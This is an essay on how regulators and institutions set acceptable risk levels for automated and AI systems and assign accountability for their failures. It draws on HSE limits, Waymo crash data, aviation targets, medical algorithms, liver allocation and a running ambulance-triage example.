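HSE developed the limits after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The inspector, Sir Frank Layfield, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and said that risk should be evaluated on the basis of public opinion. HSE chose one in a million partly because it is tiny compared with the background risk of death, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. It used its judgment to set the public's limit at a tenth of the workers' limit. For a single industrial accident that kills 50 people or more, it proposes a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year, which it derived from the risk to people living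 near the chemical and fuel plants on Canvey Island in the Thames. Ministers had judged that risk just tolerable once the plants had been improved.

Acceptable failure rates vary by field. In MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a former ExxonMobil engineer estimates that well-run refineries routinely accept, at most, very roughly a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of one death from a single source. The article also gives NASA's limit on the risk of losing the crew on a single mission, which is 1 in 270. Astronauts volunteer for that risk, which affects how much risk others may ask them to take.

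HSE says that its upper limits "rarely bite", and most British industries do much better than the limits require. In construction, for example, the yearly death rate was about 1 in 21,000 at the end of the 1990s. In practice, most decisions therefore depend on what is reasonably practicable. HSE usually begins by asking whether an operator follows recognised good practice, but it admits that such practice may not exist for new or poorly studied hazards, as is the case for many uses of AI.

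A more serious weakness is that the result depends on whose risk the analyst averages. Suppose the ambulance service covers a million people. Setting B leads to ten deaths a year from missed calls, or 1 in 100,000 residents, and setting A leads to four, or 1 in 250,000. Both risks lie in the middle region, so the service must adopt A unless the cost is grossly disproportionate, and $333,000 per death prevented is unlikely to be. But only about 2,000 residents a year call about a life-threatening emergency. Among them, the risk is 1 in 200 under B and 1 in 500 under A, and both exceed even the workers' limit.

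HSE's limits do not require the service to close, because HSE designed them for dangers that an activity creates, whereas an ambulance service fails to remove some of the danger that its patients are already in. Still, the average risk over all residents is a poor guide to the risk for someone with a weak heart. HSE faces the same problem with gas. Averaged over the whole population, the risk of death from gas was about 1 in 1.5 million a year, low enough to fall in the broadly acceptable region, but tenants whose landlords skipped safety checks faced a greater risk, so HSE responded with firm enforcement.

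### Doing better than people

A regulator can ask whether the system does better than the people who would otherwise do the job, instead of pricing or capping risk. The moral assumption is that society already tolerates the harm those people do, so replacing them with something less harmful is an improvement. How strict this test is depends on which people the regulator chooses for the comparison. The average for all drivers includes crashes by people who were drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. British law on automated vehicles refers instead to careful and competent drivers, which is a harder test.

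The same choice arises at the ambulance service. Suppose its call handlers, working without the software, miss 100 life-threatening calls a year. Setting B would miss just as many, and setting A would miss 40. If the most careful handlers would have missed only 30, even setting A does worse than they would.

The best real evidence comes from the robotaxis of Waymo, a sister company of Google. In July 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, compared them with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that, per mile, the robotaxis had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that a person would typically report to the police. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates for 2021 to 2024 as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. The study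 compared 50 million driverless miles with 222 billion human ones, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

In September 2026, Waymo published figures covering 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas through the end of June. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. It estimates that it avoided 841 injury crashes, which implies that its cars were in about 185, compared with about 1,025 for human drivers. Waymo has an interest in the result, but IIHS found a similar reduction of 81% in injury crashes, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

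Waymo's benchmark is the average human crash rate in the areas where it operates, regardless of who was at fault. A stricter benchmark would shrink Waymo's advantage. If, for illustration, careful and competent drivers crash half as often as average ones, the 68% advantage would fall to 36%. In San Francisco, where Axios gives the advantage over average drivers as 35%, Waymo's cars would crash 30% more often than careful drivers under the same assumption. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate is already slightly higher than the human average, though the sample is small.

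A good average can also hide faults that a person would rarely have. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars in November 2026 because some had driven into closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. Cars that run the same software are likely to share a mistake, whereas one human driver misreading a police officer doesn't make other drivers do the same.

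A crash rate per mile does not show how many miles a fleet drives. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, although the rate per mile fell and most of the crashes were minor. Whether the city's streets became safer depends on how many Waymo rides replaced trips by human drivers and how many added traffic.

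### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

The most famous reliability target combines a fixed limit with a comparison to the past. Appendix A of the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces it to the British authorities who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned in five steps.

| Step | Figure | Fact or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Severe accidents from all causes | About 1 per million flight hours | Fact, roughly estimated |
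| Share due to the aircraft's systems | About 10% | Fact, roughly estimated |
| Limit for all catastrophic system failures together | 1 per 10 million hours | Choice to do no worse than the record |
| Number of ways systems could fail catastrophically | 100 | Assumption made for convenience |
| Limit for each of them | 1 per billion hours | Choice to divide the total equally |

The authorities took the last two steps because checking the combined probability of every hazard was too laborious. With a limit for each failure condition, meaning each way systems could fail and endanger the aircraft, engineers could check the conditions one at a time. The limit of one catastrophe per billion hours applies to each condition, although people often quote it for the whole aircraft. On the original assumptions, the whole aircraft may suffer one per ten million hours. An aircraft with 300 such conditions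 instead of 100 could meet the limit for each and still have three times the intended total.

Even the historical accident rate behind the target is uncertain. Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments* starts from roughly four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per ten million hours, and the article says that the authorities chose one per ten million because a target ought to improve safety. The other account reaches the same number, but has the authorities maintain the existing rate rather than demand a fourfold improvement.

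The FAA says that the figures are not its goals for accident rates, and that meeting one in a billion on paper isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. Designers must also rule out any single failure that could bring down the aircraft, however unlikely it seems. The FAA has kept the figures since the 1970s on the ground that the resulting safety in service "continues to be acceptable". That is a reasonable judgment about results, but nobody could have derived it from the accident statistics of the 1960s.

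### What testing can show

Choosing a target is easier than showing that a system meets it. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians set that chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

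A system with a failure rate above 3/n would get through n cases without a failure less than one time in twenty. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound. After 300 life-threatening calls without a miss, the ambulance service could say with 95% confidence that the system misses fewer than 1% of them. To say the same about a rate of 1 in 1,000, it would need 3,000 such calls without a miss, which would take eighteen months.

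Demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours this way would take three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years for ten thousand aircraft flying day and night. A single failure would lengthen the test, and a design change might mean that the earlier hours no longer counted. Developers of AI systems change their designs much more often than aircraft makers do.

Road deaths show the same limits on a smaller scale. Americans suffer a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would need to drive more than 250 million miles without a death to show that it does better. Waymo has now driven about that far. At the human rate, about three deaths would occur over that distance, too few for a precise comparison. Waymo's published figure also groups deaths with serious injuries.

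Aircraft makers avoid the problem by calculating the risk of a catastrophe from the failure rates of parts, which they can measure. The calculation is misleading when parts can fail together. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), one fire could destroy all three safety valves. Engineers therefore also use measures that do not require them to estimate a probability, such as removing the hazard or adding a safety factor.

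Nobody has a list of a learned model's parts to start from. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write that moving from everyday reliability to the level of aviation takes a "massive increase in rigour and evidence". They add that companies building products on the most advanced general-purpose models would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, a structured argument that it is acceptably safe for a stated use, but that the model developers don't currently supply one. These companies can test their products but have little evidence about the model, which is the part most likely to behave in ways they don't expect.

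### What proof can show

A mathematical proof about software covers every possible input, which no amount of testing can do. Such proofs used to take too much work for most purposes; verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, for example, took 20 person-years. AI has changed this. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after repairing bugs it found. Anthropic carried out the project with its partner Theorem.

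One of the results is a proof that test programs built from a library for RISC-V, a type of computer chip, cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, the failure rate is zero, with no confidence level attached. But the proof covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and it doesn't apply to larger inputs or other kinds of error.

A proof can show that software meets its specification, but someone still has to decide whether the specification is right. The Mars Polar Lander's software followed its designers' specification when it shut off the engines too early, so proving that it met the specification would not have revealed the error.

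The ambulance service could still benefit from proofs. A developer might prove that the program never loses a call, and that every call whose estimate exceeds the threshold enters the urgent queue. Ruling out lost or misplaced calls would be valuable, because both are serious failures. No developer can yet prove that the model recognises a stroke from a caller's slurred speech, because nobody has specified which sounds indicate a stroke. The service still needs trials for that part of the system, and must decide when they have run long enough.

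### Releasing too early and too late

Waiting for more evidence is the cautious choice only if the present arrangement does less harm than the new system would. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a study for the research organisation RAND, compared allowing driverless cars on US roads once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. It tested many assumptions about how fast the cars would improve and how quickly people would adopt them. In the long run, waiting saved lives in none of the scenarios, and in some it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

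They wrote before any company ran a large driverless service, so their results came from a model. A terrible early crash could have turned the public against the technology and led to more deaths than the early start prevented. Nine years later, there is a record to compare with their thresholds. Waymo's cars fall a little short of the 75% threshold counting all the crashes in the IIHS study, but they pass it on Waymo's figure for injuries and pass the 90% threshold on its figure for serious injuries and deaths. The case for waiting is much weaker for these cars than it was in 2017.

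In *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, complains that people expect automated vehicles to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. The complaint is fair, but it supports only cars with a record like Waymo's. Another company's software might be much worse, and IIHS warns that the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement. The IIHS president describes Waymo's cars as safer "on a limited scale".

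Evidence from medicine is stronger because researchers can assign patients at random. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without AI. False alarms did not increase. Interim results had shown that AI support cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. If the benefit holds elsewhere, a screening programme that declines to use such a system will miss some cancers each year that it could have found.

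There are still reasons to be cautious about the trial's results. The detection figure is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found then or before the next screening. It rises if radiologists catch dangerous tumours earlier, but also if they find more tumours that would never have caused harm. Cancers that appear between screenings are a better measure of the harm from missed tumours. These were 12% less common with AI, but chance could explain the difference. The researchers had to wait for these cancers to appear, so the full results came years after the women were screened. A health service that required evidence of fewer deaths would have to wait even longer.

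To compare the two kinds of error, suppose the ambulance service's handlers miss 100 life-threatening calls a year without the software. The managers think there is an 80% chance that setting A would miss 40 a year, as its tests suggest, and a 20% chance that a hidden fault would make it miss 250. Three months of calls would reveal any such fault, whether the software ranks the calls or only runs in the background while the handlers decide.

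| Policy | Misses in the first year, no fault | Misses in the first year, hidden fault | Expected misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use the software | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Start now and never check | 40 | 250 | 82 |
| Run it in the background for three months, then use it if sound | 55 | 100 | 64 |
| Start now, check after three months, withdraw it if faulty | 40 | 137.5 | 59.5 |

Never using the software is the worst policy on average, which is the simplest argument against delay. Starting without checking is the next worst. An early start is slightly better than a background trial, but only if somebody examines the misses and has the power to switch the system off. If the managers would be too embarrassed to withdraw it, they have in effect chosen to start without checking. If they thought a fault was more likely, say 30%, the background trial would be the better choice.

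Checking after release is worthwhile even when earlier testing was thorough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that before cars with airbags came into wide use around 1990, engineers tested the airbags in laboratory crashes with dummies of many sizes, including ones representing infants and pregnant women. The airbags still injured a considerable number of people, mostly slightly, and engineers reduced the injuries by studying real accidents.

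The choice between the last two rows depends on more than expected misses. If there is a hidden fault, starting now produces about 37 more misses than the background trial. If one miss in ten is fatal, nearly four more people die. Waiting would have been safer for them, and the managers who took the risk on their behalf would probably not have asked them.

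## Who bears the failures and who may accept risks for others

The figures for settings A and B count misses among all callers, so they can't show whether some callers are in more danger than others. Suppose that people calling in a second language report 400 of the 2,000 life-threatening emergencies, and that 40 of the 100 misses at setting B are among their calls. Suppose also that the call handlers, working without the software, would miss 5% of emergencies in each group.

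| Callers | Life-threatening calls per year | Missed by handlers alone | Missed at setting B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-language callers | 400 | 20 (5%) | 40 (10%) |
| Everyone else | 1,600 | 80 (5%) | 60 (3.75%) |
| All | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 100 (5%) |

The software moves 20 misses a year from the larger group to a group a quarter of its size. The total stays the same, so a manager who reads only the bottom row will think the software makes no difference.

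The service can discover this only if it records which callers are speaking a second language. It also needs a longer trial than it would need to measure overall misses, because only about 33 of these callers a month have a life-threatening emergency.

To give second-language callers the same 3.75% miss rate as everyone else, the service would have to prevent 25 misses a year. It could lower the threshold for their calls, which would cause more false alarms, or pay the developer to improve the software's handling of accents. Equal miss rates can't be the only aim, because the service could also achieve them by making the software worse for everyone else, which would help nobody.

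### Two medical cases

American hospitals and insurers use risk scores to choose patients for programmes that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared one widely used score with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. The team then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until those at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of qualifying patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

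The software didn't use race. Its developer had trained it to predict the cost of a patient's care, assuming that sicker patients cost more. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The team suggests that poverty, distrust and doctors' behaviour kept Black patients from getting care. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a developer who checked it only against costs would have found nothing wrong.

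Doctors could have corrected the error, because the hospital asked them to consider any patient who scored above the 55th percentile, but they made little difference. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme, and would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Changing what the software predicted made a much larger difference. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the team trained a model to predict costs, and 26.7% when it trained one to predict active chronic conditions.

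The manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to include the improvement in a later version.

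Britain's system for allocating donor livers is a harder case, because people disagree about what it should try to achieve. Before 2018, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues, in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, transplant centres received livers by region and gave them to patients by estimated need. Since then, a computer has ranked patients nationally for livers from donors who died of a brain injury, about half of all donor livers. The computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score, which uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*

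According to the British Liver Trust, a patient charity, the health service considered giving each liver to the patient closest to death, the one likely to live longest after a transplant, or the one who would gain the most extra life. It chose the third option. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* reports that in a simulation this rule reduced deaths on the waiting list and maximised the years of life gained.

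Younger patients waited 156 days longer on average than patients over 60 under the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm, according to the BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants*. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues wrote in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seemed unable to get a transplant however ill they were.

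This is probably partly because the score counts only survival over the next five years. Suppose two patients, aged 30 and 65, would each die in a year without a transplant. With a transplant, the younger would live another 40 years and the older another 12. They would gain 39 and 11 years, but the score counts only four of those years for each, so they tie. The model also tends to predict that older patients will die sooner without a transplant, which puts them ahead of younger patients.

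NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, told the BBC that the scheme was saving lives, but its own figures don't clearly show this. Before the change, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Since then, the yearly figure has varied between 6% and 12%. The later years include the pandemic, so the comparison is rough, and a figure for all ages can't show how younger patients fared.

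NHS Blood and Transplant updated the model's estimates in 2022, and in 2023 it stopped factoring in whether a patient was already in hospital. A full review followed in 2025. In *NLOS*, PSC Support, a charity for people with a liver disease typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties, welcomes the review committee's recommendations to stop using age as an unadjusted factor and to base the score on need, including quality of life as well as the risk of death. Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and would be implemented next. The charity had reason to be impatient, because adjustments agreed earlier had not been implemented for more than five years.

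In the American case, the developer had trained the software to predict the wrong thing, and a better target removed most of the disparity. A new target could not do the same for livers, because there are too few for everyone who needs one. Any change that moves younger patients up the list moves others down, and whoever makes the change will have to justify it to older patients too.

### Principles for imposing risk

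In a hypothetical city of a million people, human drivers kill 100 people a year and driverless cars would kill 50. Forty of those 50 would have died under human drivers too, but the other ten would have lived. Switching to driverless cars would therefore save 60 people a year and kill ten others.

If the city should do whatever has the best expected result, it should switch to the cars. Like cost-benefit analysis, this principle gives no weight to how the risk is shared. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of choosing between exposing one person to a 90% chance of being killed and exposing 100 people to a 1% chance each. The first option has 0.9 expected deaths and the second has 1, so the principle requires the first. Many people would think it fairer to spread the risk, even though this adds 0.1 expected deaths.

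The same problem arises in the city if the cars are bad at recognising wheelchairs. Suppose 20,000 residents use wheelchairs. Human drivers kill two of them a year, or 1 in 10,000, the same rate as for everyone else. The driverless cars would kill eight, or 1 in 2,500. The total is still 50, so the principle favours the cars even though they quadruple the risk to wheelchair users.

One could instead say that everybody has a right not to be put at risk by others. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a probability of harm would violate such a right. If any probability did, nobody could drive through a town where other people live. Sven Ove Hansson, who writes on the ethics of risk, keeps the right but allows exceptions for fair exchanges. For example, you may put me at risk by driving because I may do the same to you. More generally, others may expose a person to a risk if it is part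 of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage.

Hansson's principle permits the cars if everyone's risk halves and everyone can use them. It forbids the version that endangers wheelchair users, unless they get enough in return. Cheap taxi rides might greatly improve the life of someone who can't drive, but it isn't clear that they would be enough to make up for a fourfold risk of death, or who should decide whether they are.

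A third principle requires that a risk be justifiable to each person who bears it. Its supporters disagree about whether to judge a risk by people's prospects beforehand (*ex ante*) or by what happens to them (*ex post*).

The cars are easy to justify beforehand if they reduce every resident's yearly risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Even the ten people who will die had good reason to accept them, unlike the wheelchair users in the other version. But a person's prospects, as judged beforehand, depend on what anyone has tried to find out. A developer who never tested the cars with wheelchairs could sincerely tell each wheelchair user that the risk had halved. The ambulance service could say something similar to second-language callers if it never recorded their language. This principle can protect people only if it takes into account what the developer or deployer could have discovered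 with reasonable effort.

If complaints are judged by the outcome, each of the ten people killed has the strongest possible complaint, even though their risk was low beforehand. But if the city keeps its human drivers, 60 other people die, and each has an equally strong complaint, so comparing complaints one at a time produces a tie. Breaking the tie requires either counting the lives, which the principle was supposed to avoid, or treating deaths caused by a new system as worse than deaths the city already tolerates. The second option would lead to 50 more deaths a year and, applied consistently, would also rule out ambulances, since they occasionally run people over.

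It therefore seems better to decide whether to introduce a system by looking at people's prospects beforehand, provided that someone has checked for groups who would be worse off. This test will agree with Hansson's in most cases. Outcomes still matter afterwards, because the city can owe the ten families an explanation and help even if it was right to allow the cars.

### What consent can mean

A passenger who orders a driverless taxi has agreed to at least some of the risk, but a pedestrian who crosses the road in front of it hasn't, and can avoid such cars only by staying at home. If the city needed every pedestrian's consent, any one of them could keep the cars off the road, and the same rule would let any resident ban human drivers.

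Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to if they didn't know who they were going to be. John Rawls thought that they would make the worst position in society as good as possible. John Harsanyi thought that they would assume an equal chance of being anybody and choose the highest expected benefit. Harsanyi's reasoning implies that the city should accept the cars that endanger wheelchair users, while Rawls's implies that it probably shouldn't. The disagreement about principles thus becomes a disagreement about what imaginary people would choose, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that the thought experiment adds anything for judging real risks.

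Liver patients can consent to the operation, but they can't meaningfully consent to the ranking, because anyone who rejects the score gives up a chance at half of the country's donor livers. Patients also know little about how they are ranked. For eight days in September 2019, according to NHS Blood and Transplant, an untested change affected how many patients appeared as candidates when the computer matched livers to people. Any patient who lost a place as a result could hardly have agreed to the change.

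Someone who phones for an ambulance is in an even weaker position. The service could play a message asking callers to accept an AI ranking, but this would delay the call, and a frightened person would agree to almost anything. It would do better to let residents register a preference for a human handler in advance. On the invented figures, a second-language caller would have reason to register, because handlers miss 5% of such callers' emergencies and setting B misses 10%. Other callers would be safer with the software. Residents could choose sensibly only if the service published its miss rates for each group. The service would also need enough handlers to honour their choices.

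Pedestrians have no equivalent choice. They can consent only collectively, through some public decision about whether the cars may use the streets.

### Experts, the public and elected bodies

Experts are the obvious people to estimate risks. Some engineers also want them to decide which risks are acceptable, partly because the public judges probabilities badly. Troxell and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's sense of a risk depends more on how dreadful the harm is, who suffers it, and whether people feel they have any control than on its actual probability or size, which matter little unless they are memorable.

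The strongest objection to leaving the decision to experts is that they can know how likely a harm is without knowing how much of it others should accept. *Risk and Rationality* (Shrader-Frechette, 1991), a philosopher's defence of public involvement in decisions about risk, gives an example of the results of expert practice. US car-safety rules presupposed spending $30,000 to save a passenger's life, while rules for the steel industry presupposed $5 million to save a steelworker's. Experts could calculate both figures, but their expertise couldn't justify valuing a steelworker's life about 167 times as highly as a passenger's.

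Shrader-Frechette herself argues that evaluating a risk can be rational and objective even though it involves values, and that it should be both scientific and democratic. She rejects both the view that risk is a purely scientific matter and the view that it is a social invention about which no group's opinion is better than another's. She is concerned with risks that society imposes, such as toxic waste, rather than those that people choose, such as the contraceptive pill. She thinks ordinary people often judge imposed risks more rationally than experts give them credit for, though she concedes that ignorance of science is widespread.

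Excluding the public can also fail in practice. She reports that New Jersey residents took public officials hostage after being excluded from decisions about a hazardous waste facility. But participation can block useful projects as well as bad ones. Public opposition had defeated about half of the attempts to site oil refineries in the preceding decade, and her figures can't show how many of those refineries should have been blocked.

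The liver review shows how patients and families can take part in technical decisions. Before inviting them to complete a survey, the British Liver Trust explained the three possible aims in plain language, with arguments for and against each. People don't need to understand survival models to have a view on whether a liver should go to the sickest patient. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), a group of charities also asked for the calculation to be published and for independent experts to check it. This was sensible, because patients can't say much about a score they can't inspect.

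People who take part in these decisions may not represent those who bear the risk. A charity for patients with one liver disease is right to fight for them, but older patients with other diseases may be worse off if it succeeds. Nobody can survey the patients who died waiting. At the ambulance service, a public meeting held in the majority language would attract few of the callers whom setting B fails most often.

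Elected bodies have a better claim to decide for everyone, and voters can remove them. But a majority can vote to place a risk on a minority. In the example, second-language callers account for a fifth of the emergencies, and setting B protects the other callers better than the handlers would, so a council that follows its voters' interests might knowingly choose setting B. Politicians also can't debate every threshold, particularly if a software update can change its effects overnight.

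These objections suggest dividing the decision between an elected body and experts. The elected body can decide which aims a system should serve and how unequally its failures may fall on different groups, after hearing from the people most at risk. Experts can then estimate how each setting would affect each group and recommend one within those limits. The experts' choices about labels and data also involve values, so someone outside the expert group needs to be able to question them.

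### Demanding more safety from machines

People may want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers before allowing them on the road. GHSA, which complains that the public expects such cars to be flawless, treats this demand as a mistake. Sometimes it is, because someone who remembers one horrifying robotaxi crash but doesn't know how many people human drivers kill is likely to ask for the wrong level of safety. In Kalra and Groves's model, waiting for much safer cars can lead to many avoidable deaths.

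It can also make sense to demand that driverless cars do more than beat the average human driver. A careful, sober driver may already be safer than a car that only does that, and people may reasonably fear many deaths at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares a 1-in-1,000 chance that one person dies with a 1-in-100,000 chance that 50 people die. The second has half as many expected deaths, but it isn't irrational to prefer the first. Driverless cars are more like the second case than human drivers are, because one bad software update could affect a whole fleet on the same day.

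Several of the factors that Troxell and colleagues list as shaping people's sense of risk are ones Hansson would count as morally relevant, such as who suffers the harm and whether they had any say. A regulator could try to separate errors from values by giving people the facts and asking again. If someone stops demanding near-perfection after learning the death rate for human drivers, the demand probably rested on a mistake. But better statistics won't answer someone who still objects because a company is testing its cars on a neighbourhood that never agreed to it, since that objection is about fairness.

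Residents who object to having no say over driverless cars might be satisfied by a vote on where the cars may drive, while wheelchair users need evidence that the cars can detect them. Requiring the cars to be safer on average would delay them without necessarily giving either group what it asked for.

Respecting people's values doesn't require granting every demand. A woman who refuses to ride in a driverless taxi imposes little risk on anyone else, but voters who keep the cars off the road for five years impose a risk on everyone the cars would have saved, including people who would gladly have accepted the cars. The voters owe those people a justification, just as the company would owe one to the people its cars killed.

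## What accountability is and how it differs from responsibility, blame and liability

Accountability requires someone who can demand a justification and act if it is poor. A company can owe a justification to the families of people its cars killed and never give one, because nobody can demand it.

The word "accountability" comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I of England required property holders to declare what they owned, and royal agents listed it in Domesday Book. Citizens now expect the authorities to account to them instead. The political scientist Mark Bovens writes in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) that French, German, Japanese and several other languages have no exact equivalent and do not distinguish accountability from responsibility. English has both words, but people often use them interchangeably.

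### An actor and a forum

Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Suppose a city council committee summons the manager who chose setting B of the ambulance system. The manager must attend, explain why avoiding 5,000 false alarms was worth 60 more misses, and answer questions. The committee can then approve the choice, condemn it or press for the manager's resignation.

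Scholars disagree about whether possible consequences belong in the definition of accountability. Some would count any exchange in which the actor reports, gives reasons and faces questions. Bovens includes consequences because without them the actor would merely be volunteering information. The consequences can be informal, such as bad publicity that ends a career. An ombudsman who can't punish anybody may still be very good at getting people redress.

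This definition excludes several things that are often called accountability. An ambulance service that publishes its miss rates is transparent, but it isn't accountable unless a specific body can examine the figures and demand reasons for them. The patients who answered the survey about liver allocation took part in a decision, but the survey gave them no power to make anyone justify the result. A health ministry that orders the ambulance service to use setting A controls the service without asking it for an explanation.

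Accountability comes after the conduct in question, but not necessarily after any harm. The council can call the manager to account for choosing setting B before any caller has died as a result. It has good reason to, because a careless choice is still careless if, by luck, no one dies that year.

The same decision can come before several forums with different standards, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A court would ask whether the choice of setting B was lawful, a medical tribunal whether the clinicians involved met professional standards, and a patients' group whether the choice was fair to callers. Bovens is unsure whether groups like the last one are full forums, because they often can't pass judgment or impose consequences. Where they can't, the people most exposed to the misses may have the weakest forum.

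Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* (2010) calls this arrangement the mechanism of accountability and distinguishes it from accountability as a virtue. An open and conscientious developer has the virtue even if no forum exists, while a careless developer may lack it despite facing a strict regulator. A company that describes itself as accountable is usually claiming the virtue.

### Answering for blameworthy harm

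Moral philosophers often start from wrongdoing instead. In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum warned that as computers took over important tasks, there would be more and more harm that nobody answered for. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, sets out her reasoning. She took from Joel Feinberg the idea that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by faulty conduct. Accountable people step forward to answer for the harm they are to blame for. Gary Watson puts more weight on relationships. In his view, holding someone responsible requires a social setting in which people demand certain conduct of each other and react when somebody falls short.

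The moral conception and Bovens's do not always apply to the same people. An engineer who secretly falsifies a test is to blame for the resulting harm, but is accountable to nobody in Bovens's sense until some forum can ask about it. A minister who must answer to parliament for an agency's mistake is accountable in that sense, but may have done nothing wrong.

Cooper and colleagues argue that the two conceptions solve different problems and work well together. Bovens's definition does not specify who should be the actor or who should sit in the forum, and the moral conception helps to decide this. Anyone who is to blame for a harm almost always belongs among the actors, and anyone who suffered it should almost always be able to demand an explanation, in person or through a representative. The actors can also include people who did not cause the harm but can explain it or pay for it, such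 as a company officer. Because people who are to blame may not step forward, Cooper and colleagues also call for lasting institutions with the power to summon them.

Deciding who is owed an account, and of what, is harder when the harm is statistical. Setting B misses 10% of second-language callers' emergencies, twice as many as the call handlers missed without the software. Cooper and colleagues ask whether, in such cases, an account should go to the whole group put at higher risk or only to the individuals who were harmed. The ambulance service seems to owe the whole group an explanation of the risk, and each caller whose emergency it missed an additional explanation of what happened to that call.

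### One death and several kinds of responsibility

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, analyse statements of the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O". The actor may be a person, an institution or an AI system, and the occurrence may be a decision, an omission or a consequence. The phrase "is responsible for" has four main senses, which Porter and colleagues adapt from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

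Suppose the vendor of the ambulance software ships it with setting A as the default, and the manual states that setting B would raise the misses from about 40 to about 100 a year. The ambulance service's manager, tired of sending crews to false alarms, tells an engineer on the staff to switch to B. The manager hasn't read the manual or asked a clinician. The engineer has read it, assumes the manager has too, and makes the change without comment. A month later a man calls with chest pain. The software estimates a 1.2% probability that his life is in danger, which is enough to mark the call urgent at setting A but not at setting B. The call handler follows the ranking, the ambulance takes an hour, and the man dies, though an ambulance sent at once would have saved him.

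| | Causal | Role | Moral | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Yes, by changing the threshold | To configure the software and report known dangers | Yes, for saying nothing about the extra misses | Possibly negligent, but the service would normally pay |
| Manager | Yes, by ordering the change | To take the decision with care | Yes, for not finding out what the change would do | Probably negligent, but the service would normally pay |
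| Vendor | Yes, through the software's low estimate | To supply sound software and explain its settings | Answerable for the software, but not to blame if it was sound | Probably not liable unless the software was defective |
| Call handler | Yes, by following the ranking | To follow the ranking unless something is clearly wrong | Probably not | Probably not liable |
| Software | Yes | Only the task of ranking calls | None | None |

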